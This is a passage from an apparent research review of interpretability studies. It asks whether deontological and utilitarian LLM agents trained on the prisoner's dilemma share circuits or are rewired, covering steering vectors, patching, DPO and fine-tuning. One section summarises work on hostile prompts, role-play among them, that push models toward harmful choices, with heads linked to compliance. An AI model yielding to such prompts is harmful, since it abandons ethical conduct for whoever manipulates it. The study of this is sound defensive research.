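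The study also found that the subspace is already present in pretrained models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, reshapes it, but later training on people's preferences between answers does not. Tennant and colleagues began with an instruction-tuned model, so both their agents started with whatever subspace that tuning had produced. If reward training in a game also leaves the subspace mostly unchanged, both agents still use the same one. This is an extrapolation, because their model was smaller than any in the study and a game reward differs from a preference between answers.

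A defence built around a single moral direction misses attacks along other directions in the same subspace. Researchers comparing agents could make a similar mistake. Removing a "duty direction" from the deontological agent might leave its play unchanged because another direction takes over, even if the agent relies heavily on the subspace.

These results favour a common moral mechanism over fully separate ones, but they don't establish that the frameworks share one circuit. The six directions remain distinct, so training can still act on something specific to each framework. The agents could also share a subspace without sharing components, since each could write to it from different heads and the directions would still substitute for each other.

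### What rival directions have in common

Substitution can also have a more mundane cause. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one steering vector for Kantian deontology and another for act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the average difference between a model's internal state when the prompt defined the framework and its state when the prompt only asked for a decision with reasons. They added the vectors to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models answered new dilemmas. A separate language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework.

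Asking for a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score relative to its rival's by between 0.75 and 1. But in every model, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in nearly the same way, with a difference reliably below 0.06. Even at the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the pairs of vectors produced word-for-word identical answers.

Xu and Sun split the two vectors into a shared part and a specific part:

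s = (v_K + v_U) / 2 and d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

The specific part, d, made up only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was between 0.84 and 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical framework without naming one. Part of it wasn't about ethics, because the directions for an economic and a legal perspective shared a similar part. The method can separate opposites that share less, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone pushed answers toward different tones.

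If the directions in the endorsement study also contain a large general part, that part, rather than a common way of judging, may partly explain why they can substitute for each other. A good control is to subtract the general part and test whether the remainders still substitute for each other.

The steering results are also compatible with processing specific to each framework. Xu and Sun copied the internal state of the last prompt token, at every layer, from a run that named a framework into a run that didn't. This recovered at most a tenth of the effect of naming the framework. The instruction must therefore work mostly through its own tokens, which later positions can still attend to. The moral agents receive no such instruction, so their preferences must come from their weights, and Xu and Sun did not test trained adapters.

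### The same heads for every kind of norm

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence about components. It tested whether the heads behind moral judgements are specific to morality. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and five people who didn't know the intended categories checked them. The experiments used 227 pairs and 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, seven pretrained and seven instruction-tuned.

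For each pair, the researchers patched every attention head from the better version into the worse one and measured how far the model's verdict moved. An earlier search on other moral phrases had identified ten important heads in each model. These heads carried about the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for the other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Removing them eliminated about a quarter of the models' preference for the better version, for both moral and other norms. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it eliminated 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

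If the same heads serve morality, manners and self-interest, they plausibly serve duty and welfare too, although Liga and colleagues did not compare those two. Their prudential pairs concern the agent's own interests, so even the selfish agent might use the circuit. However, the models also stored which norm was at stake. Removing or swapping the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested, usually with less effect on other verdicts.

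Liga and colleagues also compared each pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version. The way the effect was divided among the heads hardly changed, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Its overall size changed more, falling by 13 to 48 per cent in the four smallest pairs of models and moving by up to 20 per cent in either direction in the three largest. The shared-circuit view predicts this pattern, in which the same parts act at different strengths. The change in the effect's size is less certain than the stability in how it was divided, because they measured effects in probabilities, and a tuned model may simply give less probability to words such as "wrong" when it completes a bare sentence.

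The stability was also far from complete. When Liga and colleagues searched for the ten main heads separately in each model, the models in the two largest pairs shared eight and six heads, but those in the five smaller pairs shared only two to five. Comparing only the top heads could easily make two versions of a small model look more different than they are.

The most important limit in applying these results to the prisoner's dilemma is that most of the tests measured words of praise or blame, while the game requires a choice between two labels. When Liga and colleagues offered the two phrases as options A and B, removing the ten heads reduced the preference by 24 per cent on moral pairs, but the effect was larger than that of every random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. An agent may therefore choose "action1" without relying much on the circuit it would use to judge the same act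 right or wrong.

### Whether ethics-related neurons stand out

A shared, general-purpose mechanism would be less plausible if models had a clearly privileged group of moral neurons. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such a group in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, which they call exploratory. They gave the model 54 moral prompts and used a tool from the research organisation Transluce to list the most active neurons, each with an AI-generated description. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed set of rules.

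About 5 per cent of the listed neurons qualified, whatever the type of prompt, but their rank varied more. The highest-ranked one was typically third in the list on trolley problems but ninth on other dilemmas and role-play. Some prominent groups of neurons, and some high-ranking neurons the paper gives as examples, had descriptions that mentioned details of the setting, such as the mechanism in a trolley problem. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's surface vocabulary may determine which features rank highest, and that the model then forms its answer within the frame those features set.

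Ethics-related neurons were thus few but fairly prominent when lives were at stake, which doesn't settle whether they are privileged. The study covered one model and one answer per prompt, relied on automatic descriptions of neurons, and involved no interventions. Dasdan and colleagues note that a small share of neurons with ethics labels doesn't imply a small role for ethics, since neurons with other labels could also contribute to moral judgments. The game's prompt uses no moral vocabulary and puts no one in danger, so neurons with moral labels might be a poor guide to either agent's circuit.

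### What different weights predict

The shared-circuit view makes a prediction that researchers can test. If the agents differ only in the strength of their components, then each component's output in the utilitarian agent should be a fixed multiple of its output in the deontological agent:

output of component i in the utilitarian agent = aᵢ · output of component i in the deontological agent

The factor aᵢ may differ between components but must be the same on every prompt. Multiplying each component's output in the deontological agent by its factor should then make the agent play like the utilitarian one.

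In the earlier toy model, head A lowers the logit difference after a defection by 3 in the deontological agent and by 0.3 in the utilitarian one. Suppose MLP B adds 2 in both. The deontological agent's logit difference is then 2 after cooperation and −1 after defection. Multiplying its head A output by 0.1 raises the defection value to 1.7 and leaves the cooperation value at 2, which matches the utilitarian agent on both prompts. If training had changed which inputs MLP B responds to, multiplying MLP B's old outputs by a fixed number could not reproduce its new ones.

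Weakening head A in the deontological agent would probably increase cooperation on any of the three views, so scaling in the other direction is a harder test. To turn the utilitarian agent into the deontological one, a researcher would multiply head A's output by 10. This works only if the head still carries a faint signal about the opponent's defection, because no factor can restore a signal that training has removed completely.

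Researchers also need to derive the factors from measurements of the two agents' components, not by searching for values that reproduce the right moves. Gemma2-2b-it has 234 heads and MLPs, while the game has only four combinations of previous moves, so such a search would almost certainly find factors that fit. In Gemma 2, researchers would also have to apply each factor after the layer's output normalisation.

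A cruder method is to scale an entire adapter or blend two of them. Researchers call the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's a task vector. *Geometry of Values* applies task-vector combination to ethical preferences, using 12,000 two-option dilemmas in which honesty, justice and autonomy conflict. Blending the two moral agents' adapters in varying proportions would show whether their play changes smoothly from one policy to the other. A smooth change would be weak evidence for a shared circuit, because fading out one circuit while fading in another can also produce it. Blending would also combine everything else the adapters learned, including any preference for a particular label. The small Llama models in *Geometry of Values* had a strong bias toward whichever option came first, and a change in such a bias could look like a change in values.

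## The case that training reconnects the same parts

The rerouting view holds that training mainly changes the connections between a model's components. If so, researchers who list only the important components could get the same list for two agents that play quite differently.

### How reconnecting differs from re-weighting

In a toy example, let a be 1 if the opponent has just cooperated and −1 if it has just defected. Head A carries the value of a to the final position. MLP B pushes toward cooperation and MLP C toward defection, each with a strength of 1. Whichever MLP takes head A's output as input has a strength of 1 + a instead, which is 2 after the opponent cooperates and 0 after it defects.

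If A feeds B: logit difference = (1 + a) − 1 = a

If A feeds C: logit difference = 1 − (1 + a) = −a

The first agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, while the second does the reverse. Yet swapping head A's output between the two cases changes the logit difference by 2 in both agents, and removing either MLP changes it by 1 on average in both. Ranking components by the size of their effects would therefore give the same order for both agents.

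Re-weighting can't explain the difference between these agents. Head A's output is the same in both, and multiplying MLP B's outputs of 2 and 0 in the first agent by a fixed factor can't produce its constant output of 1 in the second. Path patching, which tests one connection at a time, does detect the difference, because the connection from A to B has an effect of 2 in the first agent and none in the second.

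The real moral agents may not differ as clearly. The utilitarian agent cooperates whatever the opponent did, so training may simply have cut the connection between head A and the choice. Patching head A would then have no effect in that agent, but the result would be the same if training had switched the head off. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to examine the head's output, which shrinks if training weakened the head but stays the same if only the connection changed.

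### A distinction that gains influence

The closest evidence from moral judgement is *Decoded but Unused*, a workshop paper by Konrad and colleagues that compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B. They took 100 fictional moral dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote each one in three ways: sympathetic to the person responsible, condemning, and abstract. They then measured the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" as the model judged the event.

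| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the Yes–No difference, from condemning to sympathetic | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Accuracy of the best probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Alignment of framing with judgement at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish a sympathetic version from a condemning one almost as well before instruction tuning as after it, but only the tuned model's answers changed with the framing. The shift in its answers was still 10.78 on ten dilemmas whose versions matched in style, length and emotional vocabulary. Replacing names with neutral labels mattered somewhat more than this matching, reducing the shift from 8.96 to 6.19 on 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas.

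Konrad and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. The different framings gave nearly the same result for the first 20 layers of the tuned model and then separated, but they never separated in the pretrained model.

To test cause and effect, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from one framing's run into the other's. At layer 20 of the tuned model, copying the condemning state into the sympathetic run recovered 88.5% of the difference in judgement, and copying in the other direction recovered 52.1%. They suggest that the first patch has a larger effect because the model already leans toward condemning. These figures cover the 83 dilemmas where the framings differed by at least 2 logits.

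They report patching only for the tuned model. The pretrained model's answers barely differed between framings, so a patch would have had almost nothing to recover. The conclusion that framing has no causal effect in the pretrained model therefore rests on its unchanged answers. But that model may not have learned to answer this kind of question, in which case its "Yes" and "No" logits would be unaffected by most of the story, not just the framing. Asking it factual yes-or-no questions about the same stories would help rule this out.

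The components involved are also less certain than the change in behaviour. Replacing the outputs of ten heads in layers 23 to 25 with their averages removed 59 per cent of the tuned model's shift, while doing the same to random sets of ten heads had little effect on average. But this experiment also covered only the tuned model. Training may have given those heads a new connection without changing what they do, which would be rerouting in the strict sense, or it may have changed their output.

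### What the 8.4 ratio measures

The paper's most prominent figure is that alignment is 8.4 times as large in the tuned model. It compares two directions in the residual stream. The framing direction, f, is the average state on sympathetic versions minus the average state on condemning ones. The judgement direction, j, is the unembedding vector for "Yes" minus the one for "No". Alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

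ρ = (f · j) / (|f| |j|)

At layer 25, ρ is 0.307 in the tuned model, roughly eight times the pretrained model's value of about 0.037. The angle between the framing and judgement directions falls from about 88 degrees to 72. The two directions are still far from parallel after tuning, and only about 9 per cent of the framing direction's squared length lies along the judgement direction.

The ratio is large partly because its denominator, 0.037, is nearly zero. Random directions in Gemma-3-4B typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.037 is barely distinguishable from no alignment. If it had been 0.02, the ratio would have been about 15. Comparing each model at its own best layer gives a ratio of 6.0. Alignment was close to zero at every layer before tuning and clearly above zero at some layers afterwards, which is a firmer result than the ratio.

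The ratio compares cosines, which don't account for the length of the framing vector or what later layers do with it, so it doesn't mean that framing affects the tuned model's judgement 8.4 times as much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's peak alignment was 0.25, not far below Gemma's 0.31, but its answers shifted by only 3.60 logits, compared with Gemma's 12.18.

The framing direction also aligned with other evaluative pairs, such as "good" and "bad", but hardly with neutral pairs, such as "cat" and "dog". The game's action labels are also neutral, so this alignment may not affect an agent's moves.

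### One critical layer, or a bottleneck?

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person responsible is equally indifferent to both. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli looked for this Knobe effect in three pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned models (*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths.

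The researchers used 40 harmful and 40 helpful scenarios and collected 283 ratings of each from every model. They then ran the same scenario through both versions of a model and replaced the fine-tuned version's residual stream with the pretrained version's, one layer at a time, for every layer. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones, with the patch at the layer that reduced this difference most.

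| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, best layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

Fine-tuning strengthened the bias, and changing the state at a single layer was enough to remove it. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a few middle-to-late layers.

The patch is much broader than the phrase "a single layer" suggests. For example, replacing the whole residual stream after layer 15 produces a hybrid that runs the pretrained model up to layer 15 and the fine-tuned model from layer 16, so the patch discards every change that fine-tuning made in the first 15 layers. Layer 15 could be a bottleneck for the bias even if much earlier layers produce it.

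A patch after the last layer leaves almost nothing of the fine-tuned model, so the hybrid should answer much as the pretrained one does. Patching after some layer will therefore remove most of the effect in any experiment of this kind. The point where the effect changes between neighbouring layers is more informative. If patching after layer 11 leaves the bias intact and patching after layer 12 removes it, the change fine-tuning made to layer 12 matters to the bias, at least when the layers before it are pretrained.

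The models' scores on general benchmarks also suggest that the patch restored more of the pretrained model than just its bias. Raimondi and colleagues correctly report little loss of ability on average, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55.9 to 46.1 per cent, much closer to the pretrained model's 42.6. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53.4 to 59.3, nearly matching the pretrained model's 59.5. In all three models, however, the patched gap was smaller than the pretrained one, which simple restoration would not produce. Taking the smallest result from more than 30 layers probably explains part of this. A damaged hybrid that gave every scenario a similar rating would also have a gap near zero.

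The study supports rerouting less strongly than *Decoded but Unused* does. Raimondi and colleagues found that the pretrained models' average internal states differed little between harmful and helpful scenarios, and differed much more after fine-tuning. It looks more like fine-tuning strengthened or created a signal than rerouted an existing one. But they compared averages, and a probe might have found the distinction in the pretrained models too.

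### Wrappers and bypasses

The idea that fine-tuning leaves existing mechanisms in place predates the work on moral judgement. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial problems so they would know exactly what each model had learned. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model that could count the letter "a" in a string to count "b" instead. They designed the fine-tuning data so that "b" often appeared exactly one more time than "a", which let the model get the answer by counting "a" and adding one.

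The model learned this shortcut when it had seen little counting of "b" in pretraining. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small change on top of an intact ability. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a". A higher learning rate, combined with data in which the shortcut didn't work, changed the model more deeply.

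They found a similar pattern in models that write children's stories. One model, fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, included them in 12 per cent of its stories, the same rate as a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first model included them in 56 per cent of its stories and the second in 31 per cent.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a more realistic case. They trained GPT-2 Medium on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet its weights hardly changed, including those of the MLP neurons that promote insults and swear words. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

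Instead, many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the neurons without removing them. When they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the neurons responded to the shifted stream again, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

Lee and colleagues contrast this thinly spread shift with Jain and colleagues' localised wrappers. They suggest the difference may arise because preference training penalises the model for drifting too far from the original. Tennant and colleagues used a similar penalty when they trained their moral agents, so those agents may also differ by many slight changes rather than a few new connections.

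### What later studies found

Later work suggests that the bypass explanation is incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. They copied the tuned activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity into each pretrained model. This reproduced 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, but only about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

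The rest came from small shifts across the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it toward toxicity. Copying only the shifts away from toxicity reproduced between 85 and 121 per cent of DPO's effect, depending on the model. A circuit diagram of a few parts and connections would miss most of such a change, whichever of the three views the diagram was meant to support.

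The most direct evidence for rerouting comes from arithmetic. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose tasks that the pretrained models performed poorly on. LoRA training raised one model's accuracy at continuing number sequences, for instance, from 16 to 93 per cent. At each stage of training, they estimated the effect of patching each connection and kept the 5 per cent with the largest effects as the circuit. Connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate that components did. The pattern held in three models, and for full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

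Part of that difference comes from how they counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections ranks in the top 5 per cent, so it can lose nine connections out of ten and still count as unchanged. Connections close to the cut-off can also drop out at one stage and return at the next, and each crossing adds to the rate. But the changed connections were useful for choosing which layers to train. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, accuracy reached 82.7 per cent when extra capacity went to the five layers whose connections had changed most, compared with 77.5 per cent when it went to five random layers.

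Comparisons of pretrained and instruction-tuned models have found less reconnection. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined what happens when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. The 50 most important connections before tuning overlapped heavily with those after tuning in Llama, and partly in Gemma and Qwen. *Rewired or Gated?* classes all three families as "gating", which corresponds roughly to re-weighting in this report.

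That verdict depends on a lenient cut-off. The study counts a model as rewired only if the shared connections make up less than 30% of all the distinct connections in the two lists. With lists of 50, a model could replace 26 of its top connections and still not count as rewired. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also found that base and tuned models shared many of their highest-ranked connections, but that tuning changed which ones ranked highest.

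Rerouting is clearer during pretraining, which changes a model far more. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed how a small model, Pythia-1B, learned to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Early in training, information about the subject travelled mainly through an attention head in layer 15. Later it travelled through one in layer 13, and neurons in the circuit switched to the new head.

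### From one tuned model to two moral agents

None of these studies compares two moral frameworks. Most compare a model before and after training, and *Decoded but Unused* contrasts sympathy and condemnation rather than duty and welfare. Tennant and colleagues' two moral agents also both started from Gemma2-2b-it, which had already undergone the change that Konrad and colleagues and Raimondi and colleagues describe. That model already had a large framing shift (13.75 logits), and its Knobe effect was 3.08, compared with −0.09 before instruction tuning.

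Training with moral rewards may also reconnect a model's parts less than other kinds of training do. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, at the best performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, and spread its changes over many heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that activity was stronger and less concentrated in particular connections after training with PPO or GRPO, the methods used for several of the moral agents. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning makes small adjustments in many places, which are hard to classify as either re-weighting or rerouting.

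The mixed-reward agent is a better comparison for the utilitarian agent than the purely deontological one is, because only the mixed reward requires a response to the opponent's last move. If training reroutes information, a probe at the final position should detect that move equally well in both agents, and the heads that carry it should produce the same output, but the move should affect only the mixed-reward agent's choice.

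## What has been found inside models that play cooperation games

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that applies activation patching or direct logit attribution to both a deontological agent and a utilitarian one. So there is no published measurement of how much their circuits overlap, and no list of components that turn one agent's choice into the other's when swapped.

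Two existing pairs of models could be used to compare deontological and utilitarian circuits. Tennant and colleagues trained one pair on the prisoner's dilemma, and An and Du trained the other on written dilemmas, but both groups studied only their models' answers. An and Du's test prompt mentions no ethical framework, so a patching study could use the same prompt for both models. moralgym has released its Mistral adapter, which changes attention and MLP weights in every layer, but the model card covers only the model's moves and includes no utilitarian model.

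The nearest evidence comes from agents trained on two forms of one ethics, and from models that play similar games without any moral training.

### Two rewards for the same ethics

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the iterated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, using PPO and LoRA as Tennant and colleagues did. There were three rewards:

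Selfish: r = game payoff

Action: r = game payoff + 0.5 · moral score of the move

Reasoning: r = game payoff + 0.5 · moral score of the written reasoning

The study scored moves by a deontological standard. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning in each answer from 0 to 4, partly for consistency with deontology. Neither score rewards a high total payoff, so the study has no utilitarian agent. It can show whether two ways of rewarding deontology change a model in the same way, but not whether training toward two different ethics does.

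Singh tested whether the agents would stay ethical when a hostile prompt told them not to. In 30 short scenarios, each model chose one of four actions, which Singh had rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and three other faults. The table gives the rise in the average rating across five kinds of hostile prompt, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | No training | Selfish reward | Action reward | Reasoning reward |
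|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

Both moral rewards made the Gemma models much harder to corrupt. The differences for Llama are too small to tell from chance. Moral training also lowered the 27B model's accuracy on questions from the ETHICS benchmark, from 78 to 66.5 per cent with either reward.

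Singh then repeated the training on the 27B model with hostile prompts in a quarter of the episodes, and tested it on 205 scenarios with five random seeds. Singh also added a control in which copies of the model received a random number between 0 and 4 as their reward. The rating rose by 0.175 in the original model and by 0.168 in a noise-rewarded copy trained on hostile prompts, but by only 0.045 with the action reward and 0.030 with the reasoning reward. Therefore, neither training on hostile prompts nor PPO itself can explain the improvement.

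However, the control doesn't quite isolate morality, because the random number seems to have replaced the game payoff as well as the moral score. A better control would keep the payoff, include the hostile prompts and leave out only the moral score. It is also unclear how the action reward could have steered training. Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds, so the moral score for its moves was positive in only 10 of 3,040 answers. Singh suggests that even such rare rewards can steer training, but accepts that an equally rare reward with no moral content might have done the same.

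### What changed inside the 27B model

Singh compared the models' internal states using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of prompts. A score of 1 means the arrangements match. Averaged over the 46 layers, similarity to the original model was 0.824 for the agent with the reasoning reward, 0.830 for the one with the action reward and 0.981 for the noise-rewarded copy. Layer 12 best separated hostile prompts from normal ones in both moral agents, compared with layer 20 in the other two models.

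Each of these near-identical scores measures a moral agent's distance from the original model. Two models can move equally far from it in different directions, so the scores don't show that the two agents work in the same way. Singh did not compare the moral agents with each other. The shared move to layer 12 is somewhat better evidence that the two forms of reward had similar effects, though it concerns how the agents register a hostile prompt, not how they choose.

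The similarity was lowest after the first layer, below 0.1 for both moral agents. Singh takes this as a sign that training changed how the model first encodes the prompt, but it may be an artefact. If Singh measured the last token, as in the steering experiment, its state after one layer would reflect little of the rest of the prompt and so would hardly vary between prompts. CKA ignores the overall scale of the variation, so a tiny change in that state could produce a very low score.

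The steering experiment is more informative. Singh averaged the difference between the reasoning-rewarded agent's state and the original model's at layer 21, over 1,025 hostile prompts, and added the resulting direction to the original model. The rise in the rating fell from 0.173 to 0.054. Full training had brought it down to 0.030, so the share of training's benefit that steering recovered was

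(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 0.83

The effect depended on the layer. At half that strength, adding the direction at layer 21 cut the rise to 0.107, but adding it at layer 24 left the rise at 0.167. Adding it at layer 18 gave a rise of 0.190, slightly larger than without steering.

The layers after layer 21 had received no moral training, yet they turned the added direction into more ethical choices. Much of what the trained agent needed was therefore already in the original model, which is moderate evidence against the idea that training builds a new circuit. The result doesn't distinguish between the shared-circuit and rerouting views, because the direction combines the effects of all the changes training made in earlier layers, whether to the strength of components or to the connections between them. The experiment also had no utilitarian agent, so it can't show whether training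 toward a different ethics would rely on the same later layers.

Relative to full training, steering worked about as well on hostile prompts that involve role-play as a named fictional character as it did on other hostile prompts. On the role-play prompts, steering lowered the rating from 0.280 to 0.198 and full training lowered it to 0.167, so steering achieved 73 per cent of the reduction from training. The shares for three of the other hostile prompts are 64, 76 and 91 per cent. Singh describes role-play as an exception that steering could not handle, with only 29 per cent recovered, but that figure is the percentage fall in the rating itself, and training also worked least well on role-play.

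Singh attributes the supposed exception to competing groups of attention heads. In the reasoning-rewarded agent, Singh zeroed 160 heads in five of the 46 layers, one at a time, while the model answered 30 role-play scenarios. Removing any one of 25 "alignment" heads worsened the average rating by more than 0.02, and removing any one of 38 "compliance" heads improved it by more than 0.02.

The threshold is low, because an average change of 0.02 over 30 scenarios is a total of 0.6, and a single scenario could account for that if the model switched from a mild action to a bad one. Singh doesn't report how much the rating varies when nothing relevant changes, and chance would also produce a mixture of small positive and negative effects that roughly cancel. In Gemma 2, zeroing one head also rescales the others in its layer. Even if the two groups are real, Singh looked for them in only one agent.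 The same heads might do the same jobs in the original model or in a utilitarian agent, so finding them doesn't support any of the three views over the others.

### A late push toward cooperation

Both moral agents start from a model that already tends to play this game in certain ways. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied four instruction-tuned models with no further training. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the only such outcome is mutual defection. The researchers instructed the models to maximise their own payoff. When the models had to answer immediately, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, while Llama-3-8B nearly always defected.

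For the 8B model, the researchers wrote 100 prompts with invented histories. In half of them both players had always defected, and in the other half the opponent had always cooperated. A probe on the final position distinguished the two kinds perfectly at every layer, so information about the opponent reaches that position almost immediately. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that this is an easy test, because any one of the opponent's moves is enough to distinguish them. A deontological agent has to respond to the opponent's last move, and these uniform histories can't show whether the model represents that move separately from the earlier ones.

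The researchers then used the logit lens to see which action each layer's state favoured after a history of mutual defection. In the 8B model, the states favoured defection up to layer 23 of 32, then shifted sharply toward cooperation, and moved back toward defection at the last layer. The table shows the late peak and the final value for the three models they examined.

| Model | Peak probability of cooperating | Final probability |
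|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 (layer 30) | 0.393 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 (layer 77) | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 (layer 77) | 0.589 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late swing a cooperative override. They argue that all three models have it, and that the size of the last correction determines how each one plays. As evidence, they say that the models' final probabilities rank them in the same order as their play when reasoning step by step. But in their results, the 70B model has the highest final probability of cooperating, yet it practically always defected when it reasoned step by step (its play was at distance 0.00 from the equilibrium). The final probabilities better match how the models play when they answer immediately.

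The early lean toward defection is also doubtful evidence of a strategy. Every past move in these prompts is "Defect", so a tendency to repeat the word could produce the same lean. In games with neutral labels, the 8B model's final answer followed the repeated action with a probability of 0.85 to 0.93.

The override depends on what the actions are called. When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square", the late swing disappeared from the 8B model, and its cooperation rate rose from 2 to 72 per cent of rounds. The three larger models, which had always cooperated, now did so in 36 to 52 per cent. When the researchers changed only the payoffs and kept the structure of the game, the larger models still cooperated in at least 89 per cent of rounds.

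Tennant and colleagues' agents saw the actions only as "action1" and "action2", so they may never have used this mechanism. A researcher who tested them with the words "cooperate" and "defect" could activate the mechanism and find that both agents share it, even if it plays no part in the policy they learned.

### Which heads carry the opponent's moves?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried to trace the override to particular heads in the 8B model. They ranked the heads by their attention to the opponent's past moves and zeroed the top five together, which changed the probability of cooperation by 0.041. Zeroing any single head changed it by at most 0.072, while zeroing all 32 heads in layer 10 changed it by 0.220. The researchers conclude that many components produce the override together.

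The experiment suggests that those five heads matter little to the model's overall tendency to cooperate or defect. But the model has 1,024 heads, and a head can attend to a move without passing on the information that counts. Other heads can also compensate for the missing ones. In addition, the experiment measured only the probability of cooperating with an opponent who had always defected. A head that makes the choice depend on the opponent would show up in the difference between the model's answers to a cooperator and to a defector, which the experiment did not measure. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that a deontological agent has no such head.

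A single direction had far more effect than the heads. At layer 22, the researchers set the component of the final position's state along this direction to a fixed value. As they raised that value from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0 to 0.925, and the model's text stayed fluent.

However, they could not find the direction again. When they repeated their search on three new samples of prompts, the three new directions were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.978, but perpendicular to the original one. Fixing the state along a new direction never raised the probability of cooperation above 0.51. The original direction clearly can control the answer, at least on these prompts. But as the dispute over patching single directions showed, this does not establish that the model normally uses it to decide.

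The study compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. In the pretrained version, the probability of cooperation climbed to about 0.99 by layers 27 and 28 and stayed high to the end. In the instruction-tuned version, it climbed similarly before the correction at the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that instruction tuning restrains the tendency to cooperate but didn't create it.

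This weakly supports the shared-circuit view, since the push survives training and only its final effect differs. The support is weak because the logit lens shows which output a layer's state favours, but not which components produced that state. The same heads and MLPs might create the push in both versions, or different ones might. The correction could be new, or it could strengthen something the pretrained model already did. Patching individual components of the last few layers from one model into another would help distinguish these cases.

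### Identifying the opponent before choosing

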